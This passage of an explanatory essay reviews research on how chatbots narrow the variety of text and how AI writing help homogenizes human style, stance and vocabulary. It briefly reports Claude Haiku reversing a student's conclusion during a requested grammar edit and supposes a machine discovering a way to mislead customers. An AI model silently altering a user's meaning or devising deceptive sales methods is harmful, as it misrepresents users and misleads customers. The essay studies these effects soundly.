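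The experiments therefore give little reason to expect that better values would win out as better moves did. Earlier research reviewed in the 2022 paper suggests that when no version of a drawing, story or norm is better by any outside measure, a transmission chain drifts towards whatever people were already inclined to produce, wherever it started. In one such study, the experimenters' accomplices gave implausible estimates, and their influence soon wore off. A value that a machine introduced once, against people's inclinations, would probably fade in the same way.

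In a 2022 simulation by Brinkmann and colleagues, a single algorithm's influence died out, but chains with algorithms mixed in throughout settled at a different level from human-only chains. Since people use chatbots repeatedly, repetition could keep a machine's preference in circulation even if it had no testable advantage.

A discovery can also meet all three conditions and still be bad. If a machine found a way to mislead customers that few salespeople would think of, that anyone could learn in an afternoon, and that visibly raised sales, the method would spread for the same reasons as the strategy in the 2025 experiment. The 2025 paper warns that people may have left some strategies unexplored for good reasons, including ethical ones.

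## Why model output is less varied than the human writing behind it

Most of what chatbots write is ordinary text, such as recipes, cover letters and bedtime stories, and it varies less than the human writing they were trained on. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked a model for short stories beginning "Without a goodbye". In all three stories the paper prints, a woman called Elara has vanished and her side of the bed is cold.

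### Uneven data and cautious sampling

A model that perfectly learned and reproduced the proportions in its training text would produce output as varied as that text. But the text is already uneven, because some people write much more online than others. Many leading models probably also draw on the same large collections, such as the web archive Common Crawl, according to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026). Models also learn rare things less accurately than common ones, as Farrell and colleagues pointed out. A model trained on thousands of recipes for baked sponges and only a handful for steamed ones will probably get the steamed ones wrong.

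Some variety is then lost when the model writes. A program draws each token at random from the model's probabilities, which a setting called temperature can adjust. At 1, the program uses the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, it squares them and rescales them to add up to 1, so a 60–40 choice becomes roughly 69–31. Another setting, top-p, removes unlikely tokens. With top-p at 0.9, the program keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their probabilities total at least 90 percent.

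Small cuts add up over a sentence. If top-p sampling removes 10 percent of the probability at every token, a 20-token sentence sampled without the cut has a 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, chance of containing none of the removed tokens. Top-p therefore rules out about 88 percent of the 20-token sentences the model would otherwise have written. In practice it often removes less, because some tokens are nearly certain, such as "time" after "once upon a."

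Sampling explains only part of the narrowing, though. Zhang and colleagues compared poems from one open model, Tülu 3, at successive stages of its training. They used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with related content get similar lists. Comparing two lists gives a similarity score, near 1 for almost identical texts and near 0 for unrelated ones. Their diversity score, 1 minus the average similarity, fell from 45.4 percent after pretraining to 20.8 percent after training on example answers and 10.8 percent after preference training.

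Here, training on example answers reduced variety more than preference training did, though preference training gets most of the blame for bland chatbots. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied several versions of another open model, Olmo 3, in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* and found that the same training method reduced diversity by different amounts depending on the training data.

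### How preference training sharpens

Preference training still halved what was left, and there is a formula for how it does so. In most implementations of RLHF in 2026, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the penalty for straying from the original model is a quantity called the KL divergence. It is the average, over the answers the new model gives, of the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its original one. Training then aims to maximise

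average reward − β × KL divergence

where β sets the strength of the penalty. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the best possible solution:

new probability = original probability × e^(reward / β) / Z

Z is the sum of these products over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a model knows three ways to make a sponge cake. It suggests creaming the butter half the time, putting everything in one bowl 30 percent of the time, and using oil 20 percent of the time. The reward model scores them 1, 0.5 and 0. With β at 0.25, the exponents are 4, 2 and 0, so the multipliers are about 54.6, 7.4 and 1. The products are 27.3, 2.2 and 0.2, which add up to 29.7. Dividing by that total gives the last column here:

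| Method | Original probability | Reward | New probability, β = 1 | New probability, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creamed butter | 50% | 1 | 66.2% | 91.9% |
| One bowl | 30% | 0.5 | 24.1% | 7.5% |
| Oil | 20% | 0 | 9.7% | 0.7% |

By the Bradley-Terry rule, if creaming scores 1 point higher than oil, 27 raters in 100 would still pick oil, but at the weaker penalty the model suggests oil in fewer than 1 in 100 answers.

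*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves a general version of this for two answers. If the answers start equally likely, the ratio of their final probabilities equals the ratio of the raters' votes, raised to the power 1/β. When 60 percent of raters prefer one answer and β is 1, the model gives that answer 60 percent of the time. When β is 0.1, the ratio is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the model gives the preferred answer more than 98 percent of the time.

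Without the penalty, the best strategy would be to give the top-scoring answer every time. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore attributes collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, and treats the penalty as a restraint that developers have to tune. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* instead credits the penalty with preventing collapse, because it keeps the probability of every answer the original model could give above zero. Those answers do remain possible, but they can be rare. A user would have to ask about 150 times to expect one oil sponge.

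Reward models can also reduce variety further by giving different scores to answers that people like equally. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 31,250 human judgments of answers to open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each item. Reward models tracked the average human rating less well when answers were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them. With β, the weight of the KL penalty, at 0.25, a spurious reward gap of 0.5 multiplies the probability of one answer relative to the other by more than seven.

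The formula doesn't always narrow the output. If the scores in the sponge example were reversed, with oil at 1 and creaming at 0, the three methods would end up at 35, 32 and 33 percent at β = 1. Preference training narrows output most reliably when the answers that were already likely also get high scores.

### Raters who like the familiar

Zhang and colleagues argue that this is what usually happens, because of what they call typicality bias. Psychologists have long found that people like things more after repeated exposure, and that they tend to judge easily read text as truer and better. Raters with these habits will favour familiar wording. A model after pretraining gives high probability to typical text, so Zhang and colleagues use that probability as their measure of familiarity. Leaving out a noise term, they write

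reward = true quality + α × log(original probability)

where α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the RLHF solution gives a new probability proportional to

original probability^(1 + α/β) × e^(true quality / β)

If the three sponge methods are equally good, only the first factor matters, and creaming gains share even if no rater thinks it makes a better cake. When α equals β, the exponent is 2, and squaring and rescaling the original shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent gives about 66, 24 and 11 percent. When α is four times β, the exponent is 5, and creaming's share rises from 50 to 92 percent.

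One test of people's bias toward typical text used 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people had rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating, but people still tended to rate the more typical one as more helpful. The estimate of α, the strength of this bias, was 0.57 using one pretrained model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another, where 0 would mean no bias.

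This is good evidence that the bias exists, but weaker evidence of how much narrowing it causes. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing is often predictable, so some of the apparent preference for familiar text may be a preference for good prose. The estimates use likelihood per token, whereas the formula needs the probability of the whole answer, so 0.57 can't go directly into the exponent. A bias in preference data also can't explain the variety that Tülu 3 lost before preference training began.

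Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy, verbalized sampling, that needs no retraining. A user asks for several responses with the probability of each, such as five jokes about coffee. Zhang and colleagues reason that a request for one joke produces the most typical joke, while a request for a distribution produces something like the distribution in the model's pretraining data. When they asked for the name of a US state, models kept answering California or Texas. But the probabilities one model gave for all 50 states came close to how often each state appears in a large pretraining dataset. In creative writing, the method raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1.

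Much of that gain may come from asking for several answers at once. Zhang and colleagues had people rate pairs of jokes from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Jokes from separate requests averaged 1.83, and jokes from a single request for five averaged 2.93. Asking for probabilities as well raised the average only to 3.01, though it helped more with poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities worked about as well as, or worse than, simply asking for many answers. The model can still produce a good deal of variety, but someone who asks for a single joke will probably get the usual one.

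### Fifty answers from each of 25 models

*Artificial Hivemind* is the best-known study measuring this loss of variety. Jiang and colleagues assembled Infinity-Chat, a collection of about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot. They gave 100 of these requests to more than 70 models and describe 25 of the models in detail, with 50 answers from each model to each request.

When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models also gave similar answers, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair of models. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81, and both opened their advertising copy for a phone case with "Elevate your iPhone with our". When Jiang and colleagues used a sampling method meant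 to increase diversity, with the temperature at 2, 61 percent of pairs of answers still scored above 0.8.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated requests make a very weak comparison. Two answers to "Write a metaphor involving time" share a subject and a length even if one calls time a river and the other a thief. Using the original answers, they measured the similarity of pairs that responded to the same request with different ideas. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of the pairs scored above 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so there is still some convergence, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes that comparison as only a guide to the scale.

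Jiang and colleagues' main example was the time metaphor, where they reported a large cluster of answers around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues used a language model to label what each answer compared time to. In the original data they could obtain, from 43 models, 90 percent of answers used a river, only 3 percent used weaving, and the rest used many other images. In new answers from 15 models, 80.5 percent used a river. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried.

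Telling a model it was a poet known for startling imagery made its answers more varied on the embedding measures, but the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance.

People have called time a river since Heraclitus, so a model that does it constantly might be copying them faithfully. Checking this would require asking people, which Schaeffer and colleagues tried on a small scale with paid online workers. They left out the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

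### The comparison with people

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, compared 22 models with 102 online participants on three creativity tests. The tasks were to think of new uses for objects such as a fork, to produce a chain of associations from a starting word, and to list ten words as unrelated to each other as possible. Wenger and Kenett excluded 12 other participants as possible bots and checked the human results against data that earlier researchers had collected in person.

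Individually, the models did about as well as the people. As a group they were much more alike. For the main comparison Wenger and Kenett kept one model from each of seven companies, so that close relatives wouldn't distort the result. The average distance between two sets of answers, where 0 means the same content, was:

| Test | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| New uses for objects | 0.459 | 0.738 |
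| Chain of associations | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Shared habits of phrasing explain only some of the gap in the first test. When Wenger and Kenett counted only one-word uses, the models scored 0.708 and the people 0.850. Instructions to be bold and original, with a promise of $200 for the best score, raised the models from 0.459 to 0.576 on the full answers. These tasks are short and artificial, and listing uses for a fork is very different from writing a novel or giving a moral opinion. But they provide the human baseline that *Artificial Hivemind* lacks, and people's answers were clearly more varied than the models'.

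It is harder to tell whether models are growing more alike. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. On a task that asked for new uses for objects, the average distance between different companies' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On requests from Infinity-Chat, it fell much less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

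Qiu, Hu and colleagues suspected that embeddings missed some differences between answers. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), they added 24 other measures, including vocabulary, layout and how an answer ends, and followed five families of open models from 2024 to 2026. The embedding distance between families fell by 10 percent, as Patel and colleagues would expect. But when Qiu and colleagues matched answers sentence by sentence, which tracked human judgments of meaning better, the distance rose by almost 10 percent. On most measures, the models became more different from one another, while each model repeated itself more. A person who always uses the same chatbot may therefore see less variety than before, even if switching to another now makes more of a difference.

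### Whose values models express by default

Researchers usually use international surveys to work out where a model's narrow range of answers about values falls among human views. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places countries on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to self-expression. A country's position depends on ten survey items, including how important God is to people, whether they trust others, and whether they think homosexuality can be justified.

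In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), Tao and colleagues compared five of OpenAI's GPT models with survey data of this kind and found that all five expressed values close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the later models to answer as someone from a particular country brought them closer to that country's answers in 71 to 81 percent of cases. This did not remove the Western default, so a user in Jordan who asks for advice without mentioning Jordan still gets answers that reflect Western values.

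That study dates from 2024 and covers one company. In the 2026 tests by Hu and colleagues, neither a model's country of origin nor the language of the question reliably predicted its answers, which suggests that the pattern is less consistent across companies. Chinese models therefore can't be assumed to express Chinese values, or American models American ones. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* also cites research indicating that training after pretraining plays a decisive role in the values a model expresses.

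Matching a country's average would not be enough, because people within a country disagree. If 60 percent of Jordanians hold one view and a model trained on their preferences gives it 98 percent of the time, the model reflects the majority but almost never expresses the views of the other 40 percent.

### Why different companies' models agree

Sharpening could produce some of the agreement between different companies' models, even if the companies have no contact. Suppose two companies' models both learn the original sponge proportions of 50, 30 and 20 percent. The chance that they suggest the same method to a user is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 38 percent. After each company separately trains its model to the 92, 7.5 and 0.7 percent in the table, the chance is 85 percent. The companies need only similar text and raters with similar tastes for this to happen. Wenger suspects the shared text, according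 to heise's *AI models less creative than many people, even as a group*.

Qiu and colleagues found some evidence that preference training contributes to the loss of variety. When they compared Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 at matching stages, the embedding distance between the two models fell from 0.252 after training on example answers to 0.172 after preference training. However, both models come from the Allen Institute for AI, so they are hardly independent.

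Models may also have learned from one another. Jiang and colleagues mention contamination from machine-written training data, and Patel and colleagues mention distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. Either might explain shared phrases better than a common preference for the familiar does. But stock advertising language is widespread on the web, so two models could each have learned it there.

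Wenger and Kenett's results suggest that the cause lies mostly outside any single company. On the object test, five models from Meta's Llama family differed from each other almost as much (an average distance of 0.441) as models from different companies did (0.445). Shared web text, similar raters and copying between companies could each explain the similarity across companies. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open, partly because companies keep the details of their training secret. A cleaner test would train several models only on text from before chatbots, with different groups of raters and no machine-written examples, and measure how similar their output still is.

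## What happens to writing when people use AI to write

People who get help from a chatbot rarely publish its first draft unchanged. They pick one suggestion over another, cut a paragraph or put a joke back in, and these choices could restore some of the variety that models lack. But if writers accept most of what a model suggests, their published text will resemble the model's, even if their opinions haven't changed.

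### Better stories, more alike

In Doshi and Hauser's *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024), 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group wrote alone, a second could ask GPT-4 for a single three-sentence idea to start from, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had help.

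Stories from the five-idea group scored 8.1 percent higher for novelty than stories by people who wrote alone, and 9 percent higher for usefulness, meaning how suitable and publishable a story seemed. The gains went mainly to writers who had done poorly on a test that asked for ten unrelated words, while those who had done well gained almost nothing.

Doshi and Hauser also measured how similar each story was to the average of the others in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Access to one idea raised this score by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. These increases are small, but the unassisted stories' scores spanned only 8.1 points. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by taking the help but readers get a narrower range of stories.

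The result doesn't depend on one embedding model. Liu and Shu (2026) ran the same stories through three other models in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* and found the extra similarity each time.

### Suggestions from another culture

If everyone drifts towards a model's habits, the people whose habits differ most from the model's have the most to lose. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Each person wrote four short pieces in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. About half saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed, and could press Tab to accept one.

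The first food the AI suggested to Indian participants was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. People accepted only 12 percent of suggestions, but accepted text made up 53 percent of the average Indian essay and 42 percent of the average American one.

The average similarity between an Indian and an American essay on the same topic was 0.48 without AI suggestions and 0.54 with them. To find out which group's writing had changed, Agarwal and colleagues compared assisted essays from each country with unassisted essays from the other. Suggestions brought Indian writing 0.22 standard deviations closer to unassisted American writing, and American writing 0.12 standard deviations closer to unassisted Indian writing.

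The movement was mostly towards American style, but the difference was modest, and Indian participants also accepted more of the model's text. The significance tests overstate the certainty of the results because they treat every pair of essays as a separate observation, even though each essay appears in dozens of pairs.

Agarwal and colleagues got clearer evidence from a second test, in which they trained a program to guess people's country from their writing. It was right for 90.6 percent of essays written without AI suggestions and 83.5 percent of those written with them. For the emails, which didn't require writers to name a dish or a festival, accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 percent. Always guessing "India" would have been right for 55 percent of the assisted emails. Better grammar doesn't seem to explain the drops in accuracy, since suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both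 countries.

One participant who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family and lighting earthen lamps. An AI-assisted essay on Diwali focused on family gatherings, gifts, happiness and warmth. An unassisted essay on biryani described the Malabar style, with nutmeg, lemon pickle and date chutney, while an assisted one praised the dish's rich flavours and aromatic rice.

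There is much less evidence that the suggestions changed what people chose to write about. Sushi appeared in three assisted Indian essays and in no unassisted ones. Three of 24 unassisted Indian participants chose Christmas, as did five of 36 assisted ones. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, as Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge.

### What rewriting removes

Many people write a draft themselves and then ask a chatbot to polish it. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) is the largest investigation of this practice, covering more than 880,000 texts from seven datasets in three studies. It appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* on 24 August 2026, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

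In the first study's rewriting experiment, Sourati and colleagues took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts of computer science papers, all written before ChatGPT's release. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite them, using plain requests such as to rephrase the text or correct its grammar. They then gave each text a complexity score, the average of five measures that include how often words repeat, how many words occur only once, and how far apart grammatically linked words are. They measured the variance of these scores, which is low when the texts are about equally complex. This variance does not measure differences in subject, so essays on a hundred different topics could have almost no variance.

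The paper's headline result is that rewriting reduced this variance by 21 to 50 percent. Its main table covers twelve combinations of model, request and type of text. Variance fell by a statistically significant amount in ten of them, though in one of those it fell by only about 18 percent. In another combination, the fall could be due to chance. Variance rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111 when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of abstracts. So rewriting usually makes texts more uniform in complexity, but the effect depends on the model and the request.

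The second study used texts by people whose traits were known, including speeches by 710 members of the US Congress and essays by students who had taken a personality test. Programs learned to guess these traits from the original texts, then guessed again from rewritten versions. Their average score fell by about six points out of 100. For political party it fell from 66 to 59, where random guessing would score 49. The errors leaned toward classifying writers as older, as Democrats, and as having strong moral concerns but less empathy.

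Part of this drop may have come from testing the programs on a kind of text they had never seen. A program trained on rewritten speeches might identify a speaker's party from other clues. But Agarwal and colleagues trained separate programs on assisted and unassisted essays and still found a drop, so unfamiliar text is probably not the whole explanation.

The third study examined which clues about the writers were lost. Men and women differed in their use of negative emotion words by 0.25 standard deviations in the original texts, but by only 0.09 after rewriting. The link between these words and neuroticism remained intact. However, the paper counts some clues as lost even though they hardly changed. For example, the correlation between extraversion and pronoun use fell from 0.064 to 0.055, which was enough to make it statistically insignificant.

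### Has published writing become more uniform?

These experiments show what happens to a text that goes through a model. To see whether writing in general has changed, Sourati and colleagues also tracked the complexity of about 318,000 Reddit stories, 380,000 local news articles from the website Patch, and 80,000 computer science abstracts, month by month from January 2018. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the variance in complexity declined in all three. In the abstracts, it was already falling before the release and then fell faster.

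Other things also changed after 2022, so Sourati and colleagues used a detection program to estimate how much of the text was AI-written each month. They then tested whether past AI use and past variance together predicted variance better than past variance alone. They did for the abstracts and the Reddit stories, but not for Patch. The Reddit result is fragile, because the test used 20 past months of both series to explain only 83 months of data. Patch was also the only source where variance dropped abruptly when ChatGPT appeared. That drop may well have had another cause, since it was so sudden and the test detected no link to AI use.

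Liu and Shu show that a before-and-after comparison can easily mislead. An earlier study by Liu had found that conservatives' comments on Reddit became more alike after late 2022, while liberals' comments changed far less. When Liu and Shu cut the same long comments to 10 words and then to 150, the longer versions scored as more alike, and the difference was eight times the effect in the earlier study. They then replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, regardless of subject, author or date. This reproduced 81 percent of the difference between conservatives and liberals, which means the embedding model's similarity scores had mostly reflected length.

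Changes in length could also affect Sourati and colleagues' complexity scores, which don't come from embeddings, because longer texts repeat more words. Randomised experiments are safer, but length can still affect their results. The assisted stories in Doshi and Hauser's experiment were 10 to 17 percent longer than the others. When Liu and Shu allowed for length, using the embedding model from the earlier Reddit study, the effect shrank so much that chance could just about explain it.

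### When help changes the argument

Rewriting barely changed meaning by Sourati and colleagues' measure. The embedding similarity between original and rewrite was above 0.95 in 87 percent of cases, and four of the researchers judged the stories in 20 pairs to be very similar in content. But an essay can reach a different conclusion while keeping nearly all its content.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared how students and three models revised the same 86 essays about self-driving cars, which the university students had written in 2021. A human expert had commented on each draft, and the students had revised their own work. The models received the same drafts and comments. The students made small changes in many different directions. The models made larger changes, mostly in the same direction, and cut pronouns by 40 to 60 percent when asked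 for a general revision.

Even when asked only to correct grammar, an AI could change an essay's meaning. One student concluded that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so America was perhaps not ready for them. Claude Haiku, asked for a grammar edit, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It kept the conclusion that America was not ready, which no longer followed.

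Abdulhai and colleagues call such changes frequent, but their measurements suggest that grammar requests change essays far less than other requests do. On one embedding measure, grammar edits without the expert's comments moved essays by 0.039 with Gemini and 0.051 with GPT-5 mini, compared with 0.347 and 0.240 for what the paper calls minimal edits. For those "minimal" edits, the models were told to rewrite the essay at a similar length, so large changes are unsurprising. On another embedding measure, adding the expert's comments to a grammar request roughly tripled its effect. Some of those comments concerned claims and evidence, and a model that received both may have been acting on the comments.

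In an experiment from the same paper, 100 Americans wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them, chosen at random, could use a chatbot. Of these, 28 used it lightly or not at all, and the other 27, the heavy users, had it write much of the text. GPT-4o classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9 percent higher among heavy users than among people without a chatbot. Heavy users also said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them.

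But heavy users chose to rely on the chatbot that much. Someone with no strong view about money may be more likely both to let the chatbot write the essay and to write a neutral one without it. The questionnaires covered writing and AI but not money, so they don't show whether the chatbot moved people's essays away from what they believed.

A larger experiment asked people for their opinions first, and its results point the other way. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 1,501 British adults rate their agreement with political proposals, list their reasons and write a paragraph. A model then used one of these to write its own version, which the writers could edit until it reflected their opinion. They edited it only 23 percent of the time, and 63 percent of the time they preferred the model's version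 to their own. Readers who didn't know which paragraphs were AI-assisted rated the writers of those paragraphs as 4.5 points out of 100 more extreme in their opinions and 7.8 points more confident.

The two results are compatible if models exaggerate an opinion they are given and hedge when they aren't given one. Röttger and colleagues also found that although AI made writers seem more extreme, readers' impressions of them varied less on 22 of 29 measures. For instance, people whose own paragraphs sounded unsure seemed much more confident with AI help, while those who already sounded confident changed little.

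Most writers said they didn't want AI to make their politics seem more extreme. In a follow-up, warning them that it might do so did not reliably change how often they edited or preferred the text.

### From style to values

Style, topic, stance and meaning can change independently. Suppose a hundred bakers ask a chatbot to polish their blog posts about sponge cake, half of them arguing for butter and half for oil. The chatbot could give every post the same cheerful tone but leave the arguments unchanged. Or it could keep each baker's style but turn every post into an argument for butter. Someone who measured only style would find homogenization in the first case but miss it in the second.

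Computer code makes it easier to separate how people express a solution from the solution itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) studied 61,565 entries to contests on Kaggle, where people compete to build the best predictive model. Many entries set a random seed, a number that makes a program's random choices repeatable. Almost any number works, but programmers like 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. When ChatGPT came out, about 42 percent of entries with a seed used 42. In May 2026, 91.9 percent did.

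Variable names and routine steps such as loading data also became more alike, but the choice of machine-learning algorithm did not. Entries also did not become significantly more alike over time when compared using an embedding model designed to capture what code is for. In contests with more AI-written code, entries were somewhat more alike on this measure too, though the link was about half as strong as for surface wording. Burtch's explanation is that people tell the model which choices they care about, so only the choices they leave to it converge.

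If this is right, the values in a text depend on whether the writer already had a view. A baker who feels strongly about butter will probably notice if a chatbot argues for oil, but a baker with no view who asks for 500 words on which fat is best will publish the model's view. Having a view doesn't fully protect the writer, because the student essays show that a model can alter a conclusion the writer supplied, and Röttger and colleagues' participants rarely made corrections even when they had just written down what they thought. Whether writers come to believe what they have published is a separate question.

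Some texts, such as peer reviews, are judgments. A detection program classified 21 percent of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a large AI conference, as machine-written, although the conference forbade this. Abdulhai and colleagues compared about 9,000 of these with 9,000 human reviews of the same papers. The human reviewers were 32 percent more likely to praise a paper's clarity, while the machine-written reviews were 136 percent more likely to comment on whether others could reproduce the work. The machine-written reviews also gave slightly higher scores, averaging 4.43 against 4.13. Reviewers who have AI write their reviews may have had different priorities to begin with. But the conference uses reviews to decide which papers to accept, so the model's criteria can affect those decisions even if no reviewer has adopted them.

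## What people keep from a model: words and opinions

A writer can publish a chatbot's sentence without changing her own habits. A model changes how people write unaided, or how they rate answers, only if its influence lasts after they close the program. Researchers have looked for lasting changes in people's words and opinions. The best data on words cover more than nine years of speech, but only small choices such as "delve" over "explore". Experiments on opinions have covered serious matters such as the death penalty, but they measure people's views soon after the writing task.

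### Words in unscripted speech

Written text is poor evidence of which words people keep from a model, because a chatbot's words can reach the page without entering the writer's vocabulary. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared the abstracts of machine-learning papers with about 1,000 conference talks. Words that ChatGPT favours, such as "significant", had become more common in both, though the increase was smaller in the talks. But some speakers may have used a chatbot to prepare their talks.

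In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied podcasts, where people mostly choose their words as they talk. Two of the researchers, Levin Brinkmann and Iyad Rahwan, also co-wrote the 2023 machine culture proposal. The July 2026 version of the paper covers English-language episodes from January 2017 to April 2026. The researchers kept an episode only if ten minutes from the middle contained at least two speakers and four exchanges. Scripted dialogue could also pass that test, so three people rated short samples for signs of spontaneity, such as filler words, hesitations and corrections. A program trained on these ratings then classified the rest with about 90 percent accuracy. This left 824,634 episodes, or about 737,000 hours of talk.

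To find out which words ChatGPT prefers, Yakura and colleagues had three early GPT models polish, improve or rephrase older scientific abstracts. For each word, they compared the share of abstracts that contained it before and after editing:

GPT score = ln(p after / (1 − p after)) − ln(p before / (1 − p before))

Here p is the share of abstracts that contain the word, and ln is the natural logarithm. A word that appears in 1 percent of the originals and 40 percent of the edited versions scores about 4.2. "Delve" had the highest score, above 4.

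A word that became more common after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 might have been rising anyway. Yakura and colleagues used synthetic control to estimate how often people would have said each word without ChatGPT. For "delve", they combined other words whose use had followed a similar path over the six years before the release, matching the use of "delve" as closely as possible. They left out the words closest to it in meaning, which ChatGPT might have affected too, and any word that the models clearly overused or underused. If the combination later predicts that 1 percent of episodes will contain "delve", and 1.44 percent do, the word is 44 percent more common than expected.

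In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44 percent above its expected level 13 to 18 months after the release, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 22 to 63 percent. Yakura and colleagues repeated the procedure on 100 comparison words, and none rose as far above its expected level. The excess was about 30 percent in education and business podcasts, though the education result could more easily be due to chance. It was only 9 percent in a mixed sample, and in sports podcasts "delve" became slightly rarer.

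The pattern extends beyond one word. Of the 36 words in the top 1 percent of GPT scores, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them clearly so, and eight became rarer, two of them clearly. Yakura and colleagues found no such rise when they pretended that ChatGPT had come out at various earlier dates.

"Underscore" was one of the words that clearly became rarer in speech. Yet *How Did Writing Change At CHI* (2026) found that its use in papers for CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, had risen about tenfold by 2026. Apparently a word typical of chatbots can spread through a field's papers without becoming more common in speech.

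Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, found a similar but weaker pattern in 22 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts. They compared equal numbers of episodes of each show from before and after 2022. Of 20 words associated with AI, 14 became more common and 6, including "crucial" and "realm", became rarer. The overall rise was moderate, while synonyms of these words showed no significant overall change. "Delve" rose by 47 percent, but it is so rare in speech that this could be chance. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the change.

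Podcasts also don't show where a speaker got a word. A host could have picked up "meticulous" from ChatGPT, from an article that ChatGPT had edited, or from a guest who uses ChatGPT a lot. In each case the model's word choice has spread to human speech, but only in the first did the host learn it directly from a chatbot.

Yakura and colleagues also acknowledge that podcasters are a self-selected group and that ChatGPT may have affected some of the comparison words. All the podcasts were in English. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found AI-associated words becoming more common in 26 of 34 languages, but in written news, where the words may have come from chatbots that journalists used.

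### Picking up a chatbot's synonyms

To test direct learning, Yakura and colleagues ran an experiment with 496 people. In each of 12 rounds, a participant saw six pictures and had to identify the one a chatbot was describing. The researchers had told the chatbot which of two synonyms to use, such as "mug" or "cup", "fix" or "repair", and "glossy" or "shiny", and they randomly assigned participants to a version. After each round, the participant described the right picture aloud.

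Participants then spent three minutes on arithmetic and pattern puzzles. With no chatbot present, they next described new pictures of the same kinds of things. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the other word 23 percent. When Yakura and colleagues asked which of the two words they preferred, participants chose the chatbot's 63 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no effect. Only 15 people, or 3 percent, had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

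Participants were randomly assigned the word they heard, so the chatbot must have caused the difference. But people also pick up words from one another in conversation, and Yakura and colleagues say the effect is about as large as in studies of human dialogue. The setting may also have strengthened the effect, because participants were describing pictures for an imagined future player of the same game and had reason to reuse words that had just worked. They had less reason to do so when answering the preference question, where the effect was smaller.

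Yakura and colleagues call the result "entrenchment", which in the psychology of language means that repetition makes a word easier to retrieve. They didn't test whether the new habit was hard to displace. Participants already knew words like "mug" and "cup", so the experiment shows a shift between familiar words over a few minutes.

### Why "delve" fell again

Use of "delve" in podcasts peaked around mid-2024 and then fell. In the last six months of the data, it was 15 percent below its expected level in science and technology, 30 percent below in business and 35 percent below in the mixed sample. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed up.

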